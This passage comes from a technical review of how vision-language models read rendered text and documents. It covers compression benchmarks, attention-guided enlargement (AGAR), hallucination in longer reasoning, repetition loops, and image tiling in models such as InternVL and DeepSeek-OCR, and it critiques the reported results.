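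However, artificial pages, such as VTCBench's solid blocks of text without margins, may overstate what a model would miss in an ordinary document. Sun and colleagues also tested real pages from scientific papers, and most models did better on these from images than from text. GPT-5.2 scored 77% from the images and 52% from the text. On screenshots of Wikipedia pages, though, accuracy was lower from images (71.7%) than from text (97.5%). Changing the font of the artificial pages changed accuracy by as much as 47 points, and handwriting gave the worst results.

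### Training models on rendered text

If models use rendered text badly because they were trained on too little of it, more training should help. Cheng and colleagues trained Glyph in three stages. They first trained a vision-language model on long texts rendered in many styles, with tasks that included transcribing pages, reading passages that were part text and part image, and filling in missing parts. Next, a language model searched for a good page design by repeatedly changing the font, spacing and resolution and checking the effect on accuracy and compression. Finally, they trained the model on worked answers and rewarded it for correct ones, with transcription practice throughout.

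On LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, Glyph scored 50.6 from images at an average r of 3.3, while Qwen3-8B scored 47.5 from text. But training did not remove the effect of density. On Ruler, which mostly tests retrieval, changing only the resolution of the page images raised Glyph's score from 72.2% at an average r of 4.0 to 91.2% at 2.2 and 94.7% at 1.2. These scores exclude Ruler's task of copying long random identifiers, which Cheng and colleagues dropped because it was too hard for vision-language models.

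The best evidence on Glyph and hallucination comes from questions about PDF documents that don't contain the answer. The model Glyph started from handled 21.5% of these correctly. After the first stage of training, this fell to 14.8%, although overall accuracy rose. The finished Glyph reached only 27.8%. Training on rendered text doesn't by itself teach a model to recognize when an answer is missing.

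Glyph is also sensitive to background color. In VTCBench's memory task, the pages show one speaker's messages on a green background, as in a messaging app. Glyph scored 4.1 out of 100 on questions about a single message in this design, and 30.9 when Zhao and colleagues made the background white.

Liang, Wang and colleagues took a different approach with a method called SPIRAL, which teaches a model to answer from images as it would from text. In one version, the model writes an answer from the page images. At each token, training then compares the probabilities it assigned with those it would have assigned if it had received the text, and reduces the difference:

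loss = Σₜ KL( P(rₜ | page images, question, r₍<ₜ₎) ‖ P(rₜ | text, question, r₍<ₜ₎) )

Here r₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens already written, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The method needs no human labels because the model is its own teacher.

This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score on VTCBench from 35.1 to 54.0, closing 92% of the gap to its score of 55.6 with text input. But the training examples were of the same three kinds as the test questions. On LongBench, which the training did not imitate, the better of two versions of SPIRAL raised the score from 34.6 to 38.0, closing only a fifth of the gap to the 51.8 scored with text input. Much of the improvement on VTCBench may therefore have come from practising its tasks.

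Liang, Wang and colleagues also trained parts of the model separately and tested each version on VTCBench, with retrieval and reasoning texts of up to 4,000 tokens. Training only the image encoder raised the score from 39.6 to 45.0, while training only the language part raised it to 52.2. The model apparently needed mostly to learn how to use the visual tokens, though the language part is also much larger and so has more room to adapt.

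With suitable training, models can carry out fairly long chains of reasoning from rendered text. *VTC-R1* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to continue from images of its earlier working, at an r of about 3.4. The model solved 90.0% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 85.4% for a version trained to keep its working as text.

### Attention on the right words

Zeng and colleagues investigated whether models that answer wrongly are attending to the wrong part of the image. A decoder is a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes to the next step. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own set of weights, so it can draw on different tokens for different purposes.

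The researchers labelled a patch (the area covered by one visual token) as evidence if it overlapped a word in a sentence that HotpotQA marks as supporting the correct answer. They could locate these words because the software that drew the pages recorded a box around every word. They then measured the attention each patch received from the last token of the prompt, just before the model began its answer.

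In all four models Zeng and colleagues tested, evidence patches got no more attention than other patches in roughly the first half of the layers. From the middle layers to the final one, evidence patches got clearly more. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the early layers recognise characters and general visual features, and that the later layers search for content relevant to the question.

They also ranked all the patches by attention and scored the ranking. Each evidence patch added 1 / log₂(rank + 1) to a total, which they divided by the total for a perfect ranking, so the best possible score is 1. On questions about news articles, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.26 in the lower half of its layers and 0.47 in the upper half, but GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, a model from Zhipu AI, went only from 0.26 to 0.29.

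The pattern was nearly the same when a model answered incorrectly. Its later layers still gave the evidence more attention than the rest of the page. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models often locate the evidence without using it.

The curves are averages over many questions, so a model may have missed the evidence entirely on some of them. A model could also put a high weight on the right patch and still misread the word there, because the letters were only 9 pixels tall.

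The researchers tested whether making the evidence easier to see would help by redrawing the pages with the marked evidence 1.5 times as large and everything else at its original size. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B 1,000 HotpotQA questions with each version and counted an answer as right if it contained the correct words.

| | Right with enlarged evidence | Wrong with enlarged evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the plain page | 26.0% | 5.5% |
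| Wrong on the plain page | 21.9% | 46.6% |

Enlarging the evidence raised accuracy from 31.5% to 47.9%. It corrected 21.9% of all answers, about a third of those that had been wrong, but made 5.5% wrong, about one in six of those that had been right. Almost half of the answers were wrong both before and after.

The larger type may have helped by giving the evidence more visual tokens per letter, which makes misreading less likely. It may also have made the evidence stand out like a heading, marking the sentences that mattered. Nobody could enlarge the evidence this way for a real question, because it requires knowing where the answer is.

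### Enlarging the words a model attends to

Zeng and colleagues' practical method, AGAR (attention-guided adaptive rendering), replaces the marked evidence with the model's own attention. It works on text that the software can redraw, in four steps:

1. Draw the text as page images in 9-pixel type and record the position of every word.
2. Run the model on the images and the question, and average the attention to each patch over all heads in the upper half of the layers.
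3. Select the patches with the highest averages (eight for a single page, or about 2% of all patches for several pages) and find the words that overlap them.
4. Redraw the pages with those words 1.5 times as large, and have the model answer from the new images.

The researchers compared AGAR with two simpler changes. One enlarged the words in randomly chosen patches, and the other enlarged the whole page just enough to use about as many visual tokens as AGAR. These are the F1 scores for Qwen3-VL-8B:

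| Test | Plain page | Random words larger | Whole page slightly larger | AGAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one page | 39.7 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 46.9 |
| NewsQA, one page | 58.3 | 58.7 | 58.7 | 60.3 |
| TriviaQA, one page | 67.9 | 70.4 | 69.6 | 72.2 |
| HotpotQA, several pages | 39.8 | 40.8 | 39.8 | 44.3 |
| Qasper (scientific papers), several pages | 29.5 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 34.2 |

AGAR beat both alternatives on every test, but by widely varying margins. Which words were enlarged clearly mattered on HotpotQA, but on the scientific papers enlarging random words worked almost as well, so attention contributed little there.

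In one example, AGAR corrected a hallucination about a long chat history. James says in March 2022 that he visited Italy the year before, and the chat also mentions a later trip to Japan by John. When asked about James's trip in 2021, the model first answered Japan, then answered Italy after AGAR enlarged the selected words.

F1 doesn't show how many of the corrected answers were of this kind. The prompt allowed the model to say it couldn't answer, and an abstention scores about as badly as an invented answer, so some of the gain could come from fewer abstentions.

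The comparison with a larger page is also weaker than it looks. On the single-page tests, the slightly larger page used an average of 292 visual tokens instead of 268, which makes the letters only about 4% taller (√(292/268) ≈ 1.04). Making the whole page 1.5 times as wide and tall would take about 600 tokens. Zeng and colleagues show that AGAR uses a few extra tokens effectively, but enlarging all the type might work as well if more tokens were used.

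Legibility alone probably doesn't explain AGAR's success, because it still improved scores when the researchers started with 27-pixel type, which should be easy to read. Emphasis may help the model choose between passages it could already read. AGAR requires two runs of the model and access to its attention weights, which companies usually don't provide for commercial models.

### Telling magnification apart from splitting

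AGAR gives the important words more pixels, as zooming in on a region does, but keeps them in place on a whole page. It improves answers without cutting the image. Splitting an image into tiles usually enlarges the text too, so the enlargement alone may explain any improvement in answers.

A fair test of splitting therefore needs the whole page at 1,792 by 1,792 pixels, as well as the reduced 896-pixel page and its four enlarged quarters from the earlier example. At that size, the whole page gives Qwen2.5-VL the same letter size and the same number of visual tokens as the four quarters together. The gain from the reduced page to the enlarged whole page measures the effect of magnification. Any further change from the enlarged whole page to the quarters measures the effect of splitting, including any harm from the cuts. Encoders that accept only one image size can't process the enlarged whole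 page, so the two effects are hard to separate in those models.

Results from Verma and colleagues suggest that the number of pieces can itself affect accuracy. They joined pages into tall strips and varied the number of pages per image. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 36.9% of the questions correctly with one page per image, 72.5% with five and 79.2% with ten. Its accuracy rose even though the letters in the longer strips were probably smaller, because all strips had to fit the same height limit of 7,900 pixels. GPT-4o scored between 35% and 40% regardless of the number of pages. Verma and colleagues attribute Gemini's gain to seeing several pages together, but they did not test other explanations, such as how Google's software handles a large number of separate images.

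## Errors that grow with longer answers and reasoning

A vision-language model can hallucinate more in a longer description even if it is no less reliable about each object. Suppose that each object a model names in a photograph has a 5% chance of not being there. A description that names 5 objects then has a 23% chance of containing at least one invented object (1 − 0.95⁵), and one that names 20 has a 64% chance.

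The risk per object may also rise as the answer gets longer. The decoder takes its own earlier text as input, including any mistakes. If a model transcribes the hinges on the invoice as £480.00 and then adds up its transcript, the total will be £30 too high even if it adds correctly. The model's own text can also take attention away from the image, because the weights in each attention head add up to 1. If a decoder weighted all tokens equally, 1,024 visual tokens would get 91% of the attention next to a 100-token question, but only 48% once the model had written another 1,000 tokens. Real decoders don't weight tokens equally, so researchers have to measure whether attention to the image falls and whether that does any harm. The main studies of this question use photographs, not documents.

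### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight of them with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from. All eight did worse overall than the original models on five tests of perception. The researchers also found that reasoning training shifted attention away from the visual tokens, especially in the deeper layers, and towards the words of the instruction.

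This comparison can't isolate length, because the extra training changed more than the length of the answers. The researchers therefore made the same models reason for longer or shorter. They capped the number of tokens, or stopped a model partway and added the word "Wait" to make it continue. They also adjusted the model's internal vectors while it wrote:

s′ = s + α (s_long − s_short)

Here s is the vector at one layer, s_long and s_short are average vectors from long and short stretches of reasoning, and α runs from −0.15 to 0.15. A positive α makes the reasoning longer.

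As the reasoning got longer, accuracy generally rose and then fell, peaking earlier on questions about what a photograph shows than on mathematics problems. The photograph results cover only short reasoning, of at most 300 tokens. Accuracy fell on both kinds of question when the researchers left the reasoning section empty, so some reasoning helped these models.

A weakness of the vector method is that its long and short examples came from the models' own responses to the test questions. Models may write more when a question is hard, so the adjustment could make a model both write more and behave as if it were uncertain.

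Since perception and reasoning peak at different lengths, Liu and colleagues propose a score that covers all the lengths. For each length they measure reasoning accuracy R and perception accuracy H, rescale both to run from 0 to 1, and sort the results by R. The score, RH-AUC, is the area under the resulting curve:

RH-AUC = Σᵢ ½ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) (Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ)

If each model's own lowest and highest results set the scale, a model that loses perception in exact proportion to its gains in reasoning scores 0.5. A model that keeps most of its perception while its reasoning improves scores higher. These are the results for the models with 7 billion parameters:

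| Model | Training | Tokens per perception answer | Perception (%) | Reasoning (%) | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-R1 | Reinforcement | 90 | 62.3 | 51.8 | 0.63 |
| MM-R1 | Reinforcement | 140 | 60.3 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| MM-Eureka | Reinforcement | 140 | 62.0 | 54.0 | 0.55 |
| OpenVLThinker | Imitation, then reinforcement | 188 | 59.2 | 48.9 | 0.54 |
| ThinkLite-VL | Reinforcement | 110 | 63.3 | 50.4 | 0.52 |
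| R1-OneVision | Imitation, then reinforcement | 163 | 55.7 | 44.2 | 0.46 |

The two models that wrote the most on perception questions were the least accurate on them. But they are also the only two trained to imitate worked examples before reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good outputs), so their training could explain the lower accuracy just as well as the length of their answers. RH-AUC measures how a model's results change with length, not how good they are, so ThinkLite-VL ranks fifth despite having the best perception accuracy in the table.

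Writing too little can be just as harmful, as when models skipped steps in Sun and colleagues' mathematics problems.

### From a bad step to a bad answer

If early errors become premises, mistakes in the reasoning should reappear in the answer. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing Through the Chain*. They had reasoning models describe photographs, then checked the reasoning and the final description separately for objects that weren't there. Most final descriptions contained an invented object when the reasoning did, but almost none did when the reasoning had no invented objects.

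The paper calls this a causal analysis, but it only sorts existing outputs into groups. A cluttered photograph could cause errors in both the reasoning and the description without one causing the other. To show that the reasoning affects the answer, researchers would have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

Their training experiments come closer to this. They took each model's own reasoning, deleted the least informative 10% of tokens (mostly function words and transitions), and trained the model on the shortened text with its original answers. In a further stage, they used a stronger model to correct hallucinations in the reasoning and trained the first model to prefer the corrected version. The table shows the share of 300 descriptions that mention at least one object that isn't in the image.

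| Model | Original (%) | Shortened reasoning (%) | Shortened and corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| Orsta-R1 | 40.7 | 39.7 | 35.3 |
| MM-Eureka | 44.0 | 40.7 | 40.0 |
| MM-R1 | 37.0 | 35.3 | 35.0 |
| ThinkLite | 41.7 | 41.3 | 38.0 |

Shortening alone had a small and uneven effect. MM-Eureka produced ten fewer bad descriptions and R1-Onevision ten more, with the other models in between; three descriptions equal one percentage point. The share of all object mentions that were wrong fell for every model, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. This is weak evidence that padding in the reasoning does harm.

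Adding the corrections brought all five models below their original rates. However, this stage also trained the models on reference answers, so we can't attribute the whole drop to better reasoning. Orsta-R1's rate rose from 35.3% to 37.3% when Fang and colleagues removed the part of the training aimed only at the reasoning, and to 39.7% when they instead removed the part aimed at the reasoning and answer together.

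A competing explanation is that hallucination depends more on the kind of reasoning step than on the number of steps. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) divided R1-Onevision's reasoning into normal steps and "divergent" ones, in which the model makes associations that go beyond what it sees. GPT-5 proposed the labels and three people checked them. Divergent steps had about five times the hallucination rate of normal ones.

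That ratio is hard to interpret because an invented detail is itself a sign that the model has gone beyond the image, so labellers who noticed one may have been more likely to call the step divergent. The study also found a correlation above 0.96 between hallucination rates in the reasoning and in the answer. While the model wrote the answer, less than 4% of the attention it split between the image and its reasoning went to the image.

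Ma and colleagues then tried to change the divergent steps. Their method asks how strongly each visual token suggests a given word, and whether that support is concentrated in one part of the image or spread thinly over all of it. They call the spread visual entropy:

E(w) = −(1 / log m) Σᵢ pᵢ(w) log pᵢ(w)

Here m is the number of visual tokens, and pᵢ(w) is the probability of the word w at visual token i. These probabilities presumably have to be rescaled to sum to 1 across the image, since otherwise a word with no support anywhere would score close to zero. When the entropy of the next word exceeds 0.5, the method multiplies each candidate's probability by e^(−0.75 E), which roughly halves it for a word whose support is spread evenly.

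On PixelReasoner-7B, this lowered the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 22.0% to 15.4%. Applying the penalty to every step gave 16.1% and slightly reduced accuracy in mathematics, while applying it only to normal steps gave 21.8%. Ma and colleagues take this as support for their account, but the method defines divergent steps as those with high entropy, so an entropy penalty is bound to have little effect on normal steps. PAI, a method that increases attention to the image, is a more useful comparison. Applied to the same divergent steps, it lowered the rate only to 19.6%, so low attention to the image is probably only part of the problem.

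### Length or context

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, attribute these hallucinations to the need to keep adding new details that fit the text so far, rather than to length itself. On their account, a large vision-language model (LVLM) asked for a detailed description first names what it recognises, then invents things when it runs out.

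They first confirmed that invented objects tend to come late in a description, in tests of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL Chat and MiniGPT-4 on 500 photographs. This fits their account, but also accumulated error and declining attention. They then changed what the model had left to describe. In one experiment, they put true sentences about the photograph in the prompt and asked for other details. Every prompt had four sentences, with filler replacing any missing facts. The more facts the prompt contained, the earlier the invented objects appeared. This favours context over length as the explanation, because the model had written no more text when it began inventing objects.

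In another experiment, the researchers cropped 50 photographs to a central square of about a third of the original area. Invented objects again appeared earlier relative to the length of the answer, even though the model had less to look at. This result concerns where errors appear, not how many there are. Suppose that a model lists ten real objects and then two invented ones for a full photograph, but four real objects and then one invented one for the crop. The first invention moves later, from 11/12 of the way through the list to the very end. It would move earlier only if inventions made up a larger part of the answer or were mixed in among the real objects. The result therefore suggests that cropping doesn't make the model stop when it runs out of real objects to name.

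The models also tended to invent the same objects repeatedly. Zheng and colleagues gave them five differently worded prompts for each photograph. On average, about 30% of the invented objects appeared in only one of the five responses, and the rest appeared in at least two. If errors came mainly from small uncertainties building up along a sentence, different wordings should produce different errors more often. The repetition suggests a stable cause, such as the objects the model expects in that kind of scene.

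Their results on attention fit poorly with the simplest explanation, that models invent more objects later in a response because their attention to the image declines. The researchers tested how well several signals separate invented objects from real ones, using a score on which 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The share of attention on the image scored 44.9% for LLaVA-1.5, 64.3% for MiniGPT-4 and 57.3% for Qwen-VL, while an object's position in the response scored about 71% for all three. The pattern of attention across the image was a better signal. The researchers made the model continue a finished description with the words "There is also", which usually produced an invented object. Other objects with attention patterns similar to that object's were often invented too, and this similarity scored between 76% and 82%. For invented objects, attention was scattered over the image in similar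 ways, whatever its total amount.

Finally, they used the suspected inventions to correct the description. They ran the model a second time with the suspect objects listed after the image, which made it more likely to mention them, and subtracted some of this effect from the original scores. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of descriptions with an absent object fell from 52.2% to 41.6%, while the average length stayed almost the same (100.8 against 100.0) and the model mentioned nearly as many real objects. Long descriptions therefore don't have to contain so many inventions. This result is weaker evidence that context causes them, because suppressing an object by name would work whatever had led the model to mention it.

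Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, which is that the model makes too little use of the text it has already written. They multiply each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would affect the prediction. By this measure, correct tokens depended strongly on the words just before them and hallucinated tokens only weakly, although ordinary attention maps looked much the same for both.

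They then strengthened the model's attention to its most recent words. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 51.0% to 38.4%, with little change in length. If the problem were simply that models pay too much attention to their own text, the share should have risen. The result could still fit Zheng and colleagues' account, because a model that has run out of objects it recognises has to change the subject, possibly to one that has little to do with the words before it.

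The evidence favours context over length as the explanation for these errors, though the models tested are small and some date from 2023. Transcription also differs from description because the page determines how much there is to write. Pressure to keep writing should therefore matter less on a full page of print than in a request for more detail, but it could matter a great deal in a nearly empty region.

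### Correct answers from invented observations

Most of these studies check the finished description, but many tests check only whether an answer is right, so they can miss a misreading. For example, if the question is whether the total on the invoice is over £1,000, a model that reads £1,358.00 as £1,858.00 will still correctly answer yes.

*Journey Before Destination* deals with this by scoring the steps. A judge model, Claude 4 Sonnet, first describes the image, then picks out the steps that report something seen in it (perception steps) and marks each one as faithful or unfaithful. The resulting score is

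unfaithful perception rate = unfaithful perception steps / all perception steps

The paper compared the judge with two of its authors on 300 examples. Their agreement was 0.93 for identifying perception steps but only 0.69 for spotting unfaithful ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. The score is therefore better suited to comparing methods than to checking a single sentence.

The paper also describes a way to repair the reasoning. A second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, looks for the first unfaithful step. The original model rewrites that step, with up to three attempts, and continues from the corrected text. These are the results for ThinkLite-VL:

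| Test | Unfaithful steps, before (%) | After repair (%) | Correct answers, before (%) | After repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMEvalPro | 13.4 | 4.8 | 78.7 | 82.8 |
| HallusionBench | 22.0 | 7.9 | 55.3 | 64.3 |
| MMVP | 8.4 | 1.7 | 35.0 | 39.7 |

The model had its lowest rate of unfaithful steps on MMVP, where it also gave the fewest correct answers, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether its observations are real.

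The higher accuracy after repair suggests that bad observations had been leading to bad answers, but repair didn't always raise accuracy. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B replaced Claude as the detector on MMVP, unfaithful steps still fell to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped from 35.0% to 32.0%, or nine questions out of 300. Repairing OpenVLThinker's reasoning cut its unfaithful steps from 11.8% to 2.3% but lowered its accuracy by three points. One explanation in the paper is that a model can get its answer directly from its internal representation of the image and write the reasoning as a justification. In those cases, correcting the written steps would make the reasoning more accurate without improving the answer.

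Some of the fall in unfaithful steps also results from the method itself, since the model rewrites a flagged step until the detector no longer flags it or the attempts run out. The detector and the judge are closely related models whose verdicts nearly always match. Even so, about 40% of the 5,532 steps that the detector flagged were still unfaithful after three attempts. Prompting a model to check the image again often isn't enough if it couldn't make out the detail the first time.

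### Repetition loops

The most obvious form of drift in transcription is the repetition loop, in which a model writes the same words or lines over and over. The model predicts each token partly from the text it has already written, so each copy makes another more likely. The loop may end only when the model reaches its output limit.

Loops are rare but have a large effect on average scores. If a model transcribes a page of 2,000 characters perfectly and then repeats a 50-character line 100 times, correcting the transcript requires 5,000 deletions, for a character error rate of 250%.

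Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin (2026), in *LightOnOCR*, tried to stop LightOnOCR-2, a one-billion-parameter transcription model, from looping. They included blank pages in its training data to teach it to write nothing when a page had no text. They then used reinforcement learning, with a penalty for repetitive output and a check that the model ended its transcript properly. To count loops, they compressed each transcript with a standard program. Repeated text compresses well, so they flagged any transcript that shrank to less than 13% of its original size.

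Reinforcement learning lowered the share of flagged transcripts from 1.14% to 0.50% on a test of 1,403 pages. The training also used a compression check as a penalty, so the model may partly have learned to avoid the kind of loop that compression detects. A shorter loop at the end of a long page could escape the count. The same training also rewarded correct formulas and formatting, and the model's overall score on the test rose from 81.8 to 83.2. But its score on old scans fell from 47.0 to 42.2, so fewer loops don't guarantee better transcripts of difficult pages.

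Splitting a page limits how much of the transcript one loop can ruin, and cropping has stopped some loops on newspaper pages. But splitting also creates more outputs in which a loop can start. If each output had a 0.5% chance of looping regardless of its length, splitting a page into ten regions would raise the chance of at least one loop from 0.5% to 4.9% (1 − 0.995¹⁰). Splitting therefore makes loops less likely only if shorter outputs are much less likely to start one.

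### What shorter outputs should change

The same reasoning applies to other errors. Suppose that the chance of an error is a + bt for the t-th item in an answer, where a is a constant risk and b is the rate at which the risk grows. An answer with n items then has about

an + bn²/2

errors. If a system divides the items equally among k regions and starts a new output for each, the expected number is about

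an + bn²/(2k)

Splitting the answer into k equal parts doesn't change the number of errors from the constant part, a, but divides the number from the growing part, b, by k. With 40 items, a = 0.01 and b = 0.001, one long answer has about 1.2 errors, while four answers of ten items have about 0.6 in total. If b is zero, splitting doesn't change the total, because the model still has to write the same 40 items.

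The straight line is a convenient assumption, and experiments by Zheng and colleagues suggest one way it could be wrong. If the risk depends on how much real content is left to describe, it will rise sooner in a sparse region than on a full page. In that case, a prompt that allows the model to write nothing, or training on blank pages, may matter as much as the size of the region.

Errors can also return when a system combines the parts. Joining the transcripts in order adds no new text, but a model that writes a summary or an answer from all the partial outputs again has a long text to work from and can stray from it as it writes. It may also no longer have the image, so it couldn't check a misread £480.00 from one region before relying on it. None of the experiments above combined outputs from separate regions. A direct test would count unsupported claims in both the regional outputs and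 the combined answer, because a low count in the regional outputs is of little use if the combined answer has a high one.

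## Splitting an image into grid tiles inside the model

Many vision-language models automatically split large images into tiles before encoding them. The user uploads one image and gets one answer, and may never know that the image was split. Tiling can make small print easier to read, but the decoder still writes a single answer of the same length, so tiling inside the model doesn't reduce errors that build up as the model writes.

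### How a page becomes tiles

Developers use tiling because many image encoders accept only one image size, such as 448 by 448 pixels. InternVL, a family of open models, is the usual example. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) describes how it chooses a grid, and *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) describes how such models encode the tiles. The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose a grid of at most twelve tiles whose proportions are closest to those of the image.
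2. Resize the image to fill the grid exactly. A grid of two by two tiles needs 896 by 896 pixels.
3. Cut the image into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels.
4. Encode each tile separately. Patches in the same tile can exchange information through attention, but patches in different tiles can't.
5. Shrink the whole image to the size of one tile, and encode this thumbnail in the same way.
6. Join the visual tokens from the tiles and the thumbnail into one sequence.
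7. Give the decoder this sequence and the question, and let it write one answer.

The number of visual tokens per tile is

N = HW / (D²P²)

Here H and W are the height and width of the tile in pixels, P is the side of a patch in pixels, and D is the side, in patches, of the block that the model merges into one token. With 14-pixel patches and two-by-two blocks, a tile of 448 by 448 pixels gives 448² / (2² × 14²) = 256 tokens.

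The 896-by-896-pixel page from the earlier examples fits a two-by-two grid. InternVL3.5 represents it with four tiles and a thumbnail at 256 tokens each, for a total of 1,280 tokens. DeepSeek-OCR has a tiled mode that uses larger tiles and fewer tokens per tile. It uses two to nine tiles of 640 by 640 pixels, at 100 tokens each, and a view of the whole page at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, at 256 tokens. In this mode, the same page takes 656 tokens, with 400 for the four tiles and 256 for the view of the whole page.

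Tiling also reduces computation in the encoder, where attention compares every patch with every other. The whole page has 4,096 patches, or about 16.8 million pairs (4,096²). Four tiles and a thumbnail have 1,024 patches each, or about 5.2 million pairs in total (5 × 1,024²). There are fewer pairs because the encoder never compares patches in different tiles, so the model can relate those patches only in the decoder.

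The resolution of a scan has little effect on the grid. InternVL uses the image's area only to break ties, such as between one, four and nine tiles for a square image. When *Not All Error Yields to Scale* raised the image size from 224 to 2,048 pixels, the number of tiles stayed the same for 70.2% of questions.

Under this rule, a US Letter page gets twice as many tiles as an A4 page because of its shape. The width of an A4 page is 0.707 times its height, which is slightly closer to 2/3 than to 3/4, so it gets a grid of two by three tiles, or 896 by 1,344 pixels. The ratio for US Letter is 0.773, which is closer to 3/4, so it gets three by four tiles, or 1,344 by 1,792 pixels. Scanning the A4 page at a higher resolution wouldn't give it more tiles.

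### When cutting adds detail

Cutting an image gives the model more detail only if the model would otherwise have shrunk the image. If InternVL had to fit the 896-pixel page into a single tile, 12-pixel letters would shrink to 6 pixels, but with four tiles they stay at 12. Qwen2.5-VL accepts the page at full size, so cutting it into quarters without enlarging them would add no detail.

DeepSeek-OCR is an intermediate case. Its whole-page view is larger than 896 pixels, so the tiles recover no lost pixels. They still spread the text over more tokens, because each tile token covers a square about 45 page pixels wide, compared with 56 for the whole-page view.

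Tiling should therefore help most on large, crowded pages, and Wei and colleagues found that it did when they tested DeepSeek-OCR on transcribing different kinds of documents. They measured edit distance, the share of a transcript that needs correcting, so lower is better. The Base and Large modes process the whole page at once. The last column shows a tiled mode with larger tiles (1,024 by 1,024 pixels). Token counts for the tiled modes are averages.

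| Document | Base, 256 tokens | Large, 400 tokens | Tiled, 795 tokens | Bigger tiles, 1,853 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 0.645 | 0.353 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Exam papers | 0.130 | 0.109 | 0.094 | 0.079 |
| Academic papers | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.048 |
| Textbooks | 0.100 | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| Books | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.052 |
| Financial reports | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.289 | 0.034 |
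| All nine types | 0.156 | 0.117 | 0.083 | 0.077 |

A newspaper page in this test holds 4,000 to 5,000 text tokens, so the compression ratio in Large mode is at least 10. Tiling cut edit distance on newspapers by about two-thirds but made little difference on books, which Large mode already transcribed well.

The tiled mode also used about twice as many visual tokens as Large mode, so the improvement on newspapers can't show that splitting the page is better than encoding the whole page in equal detail. Like the character error rate, edit distance counts missing text, so some of the improvement may come from the model reading lines it skipped without tiling.

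The tiled mode's high edit distance for financial reports, 0.289, is probably a misprint. In the five other modes that Wei and colleagues tested, the overall edit distance is 3% to 7% higher than the plain average of the nine document types, but in the tiled mode it is 23% lower. If the figure for financial reports were 0.029, the overall figure would be 5% higher than the average, within the range of the other modes.

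### A reproduction of Monkey

Monkey, a 2023 vision-language model, was an early example of tiling, and its developers reported improvements on every test. In *Image Tiling for High-Resolution Reasoning*, Jacquin de Margerie, Roger and Rish (2025) rebuilt the method to check these results. They combined a small image encoder with a 7-billion-parameter language model and trained five versions on Monkey's training data. One version received only the whole image, resized to fit the encoder. The others received four or nine tiles, with or without a thumbnail, which the paper calls a global view.

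They tested all five on six sets of questions. ScienceQA has multiple-choice science questions with pictures, GQA asks about objects and their relations in photographs, and TextVQA asks about text in photographs, such as signs. MM-Vet mixes several skills, and LLaVA-Bench asks for open-ended answers. GPT-4 graded the answers to both. POPE, which Lan and colleagues used, tests for invented objects. Its column shows F1 scores, and the other columns show percentages.

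| Tiles | Global view | ScienceQA | GQA | TextVQA | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | POPE (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whole image only | 71.34 | 54.08 | 52.99 | 28.30 | 58.40 | 78.57 |
| 2×2 | No | 73.53 | 50.80 | 39.83 | 23.20 | 28.60 | 81.86 |
| 2×2 | Yes | 78.19 | 54.20 | 49.96 | 27.10 | 30.60 | 81.53 |
| 3×3 | No | 66.09 | 38.54 | 36.25 | 15.60 | 16.70 | 33.01 |
| 3×3 | Yes | 80.17 | 53.82 | 49.63 | 29.50 | 29.80 | 77.00 |

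The results are much more mixed than those Monkey's developers reported. Tiling with a global view clearly helped on ScienceQA and made little difference on GQA and MM-Vet. TextVQA and LLaVA-Bench scores fell in every tiled version.

In the paper's table, every tiled version did worse on TextVQA, the only one of the six tests devoted to reading. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that tiling most helped tasks involving fine details, such as small text. Jacquin de Margerie and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper that simply joining the tokens works badly when the text is scattered over several tiles.

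They similarly think that LLaVA-Bench scores fall because a fragmented image makes it hard to write a coherent description. With four tiles, adding a global view restored GQA to its original level but raised LLaVA-Bench by only two points, to about half the untiled score. The global view should have helped more if the model had lacked only an overall view of the image.

#### What the POPE scores can show

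POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, so a model can err by reporting an absent object or missing one that is there. The absent objects are chosen at random in one set of questions, from common objects in another, and from objects that a model is especially likely to expect in the scene in the third. The table gives the average F1 over these three sets.

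F1 combines precision, the share of the model's yes answers that are correct, with recall, the share of present objects that it recognises:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The paper's description of POPE mentions precision and recall, but its results include only F1, so we can't tell directly which kind of error changed. We can narrow it down, because in the standard version of POPE half of the questions are about objects that are present. If R is the recall and y is the share of absent objects to which the model says yes, then

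F1 = 2R / (1 + R + y)

A model that says yes to everything has R = 1 and y = 1, for an F1 of 66.7. The version with nine tiles and no global view scored only 33.0, so inventing too many objects can't be its main problem. If it did no worse than random guessing, R must be between about 0.20 and 0.25, which means it denied 75% to 80% of the objects in the photographs. This is a serious recognition failure, but nearly the opposite of what people usually mean by object hallucination.

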